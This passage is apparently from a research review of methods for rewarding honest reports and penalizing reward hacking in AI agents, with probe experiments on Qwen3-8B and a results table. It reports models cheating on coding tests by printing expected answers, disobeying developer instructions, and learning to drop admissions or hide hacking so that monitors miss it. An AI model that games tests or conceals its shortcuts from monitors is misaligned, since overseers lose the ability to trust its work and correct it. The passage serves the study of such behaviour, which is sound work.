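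Another variation used very hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer, and so presumably believed it. Training the model to call that answer false, which was correct, removed most of the transfer. Training it to call the answer true, in line with its belief, brought much of the transfer back. This matters for any reward for reports because a grader that knows more than the agent will mark some sincere reports as wrong, and training on those marks may teach the agent to guess the grader's answer instead of stating its own belief. If the agent reports probabilities, a proper scoring rule avoids this problem on average, but a reward for a plain yes or no does not.

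After the training, the model was less likely to follow the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. It did so 61% of the time, down from 72%. Those instructions had told the model to keep its objective secret, so some of its new openness may be disobedience. Li and colleagues think disobedience contributed to the result but is unlikely to be the main cause, and they call for tests in which honesty breaks no instruction.

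They add that an instruction to conceal something may be a weak incentive compared with one learned in training. The objectives were also in the prompt, so the model could repeat them. A model that learned an objective in training might be unable to describe it, even if it were willing to answer.

### Penalties based on internal states

Developers can use a detector to find signs of dishonesty or cheating and penalize those, instead of rewarding honest reports. Some detectors are called self-report probes. To use one, developers take the agent's finished work, append the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes", and run the text through the model. They then apply a classifier to the model's activations at the end of that answer. Because the agent doesn't choose the answer, the result is a measurement of its internal state, not a report in the sense used here.

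In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared this method with a probe that reads the model's activations while it writes the code. The HackTrace probe needs no question and no extra run of the model. The researchers trained both kinds of probe on programming attempts by Qwen3-8B. A judge model had labelled each attempt as honest or as a shortcut, such as printing the expected answers to the visible tests. An attempt counted as a shortcut even if the shortcut failed.

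They then used each probe's score, ψ, as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The reward was *R* − λψ, where *R* is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ runs from 0 to 1, and λ is the penalty's weight. The table shows results on new problems over the first 120 training steps. Some training problems had a wrong test that no honest program could pass, but the new problems had only correct tests. Cheating is the share of passing programs that the judge labelled as shortcuts, and honest passes are given as a share of all attempts.

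| Penalty weight, λ | Cheating, HackTrace probe | Cheating, self-report probe | Honest passes, HackTrace probe | Honest passes, self-report probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

The strong penalty nearly eliminated the shortcuts and more than tripled the share of honest passes. The weak penalties still left successful shortcuts with a higher reward than honest failures. At λ = 0.5, the HackTrace probe gave successful shortcuts an average score of 0.88 and failed programs 0.16, so the average reward was 0.56 for a successful shortcut and about −0.08 for a failure. With those scores, λ would have to exceed about 1.4 for an honest failure to receive more reward than a successful shortcut. This doesn't explain why the HackTrace probe did so much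 worse than the self-report probe at λ = 0.5, and neither do Jiang and colleagues.

Many of the honest programs were still faulty, since only about 16% to 17% of attempts with the strong penalty were both honest and able to pass a further set of hidden tests. The prompt had also told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary" and that printing the expected answers was acceptable. Before any reinforcement learning, 22% of attempts used shortcuts with those sentences in the prompt, compared with 0.9% without them. Because the penalty was tested on an agent that had permission to take shortcuts, the experiment does not show how well it would work on one that cheats against its instructions.

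If a probe gives honest work even a moderate score, the resulting penalty can exceed the reward for passing the tests. In runs with λ = 10 and only correct tests, the self-report probe's average penalty on honest passing programs had reached 1.99 by the second half of the 120 steps. The reward for passing was 1, so these programs received a net reward of about −1 on average. The HackTrace probe's average penalty on such programs was 0.05.

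Jiang and colleagues continued ten pairs of these runs to 360 steps. Under the self-report probe, honest passes fell from 18.5% of attempts at step 120 to 2.2% at step 360, by which point the agent submitted no code in 90% of attempts. Under the HackTrace probe, honest passes fell only from 24.3% to 21.8%. Cheating had disappeared in both groups by the end, so they would have looked equally successful if only cheating had been measured.

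Self-report probes do not inherently cause the collapse. When the researchers retrained their self-report probe on more complete labels, 26.2% of attempts late in training were honest passes, compared with 19.9% for a HackTrace probe trained on the same labels. That difference could be due to chance. The amount of honest work that remains seems to depend at least as much on the probe's training labels as on where the probe is applied.

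A detector that relies on the agent's words can end up penalizing honest admissions. In one part of the HackTrace data, 93% of the programs with shortcuts named the shortcut in a comment. Jiang and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty from a simple classifier that looked at the words in the code. At first, the classifier rated a shortcut as more suspicious than an honest program 96% of the time. By step 240, this had fallen to 14%. Between steps 121 and 240, shortcuts made up 46% of the passing programs in training, but most no longer had comments, so the penalty had removed the admissions without stopping the cheating. Another classifier, which checked features such as whether the expected answers appeared in the code, still worked after 240 steps.

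The risk extends beyond comments in code. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) finds that penalties from a monitor can teach a model to evade the monitor. It also cites Baker and colleagues (2025) for evidence that penalizing the reward hacking visible in a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide the hacking.
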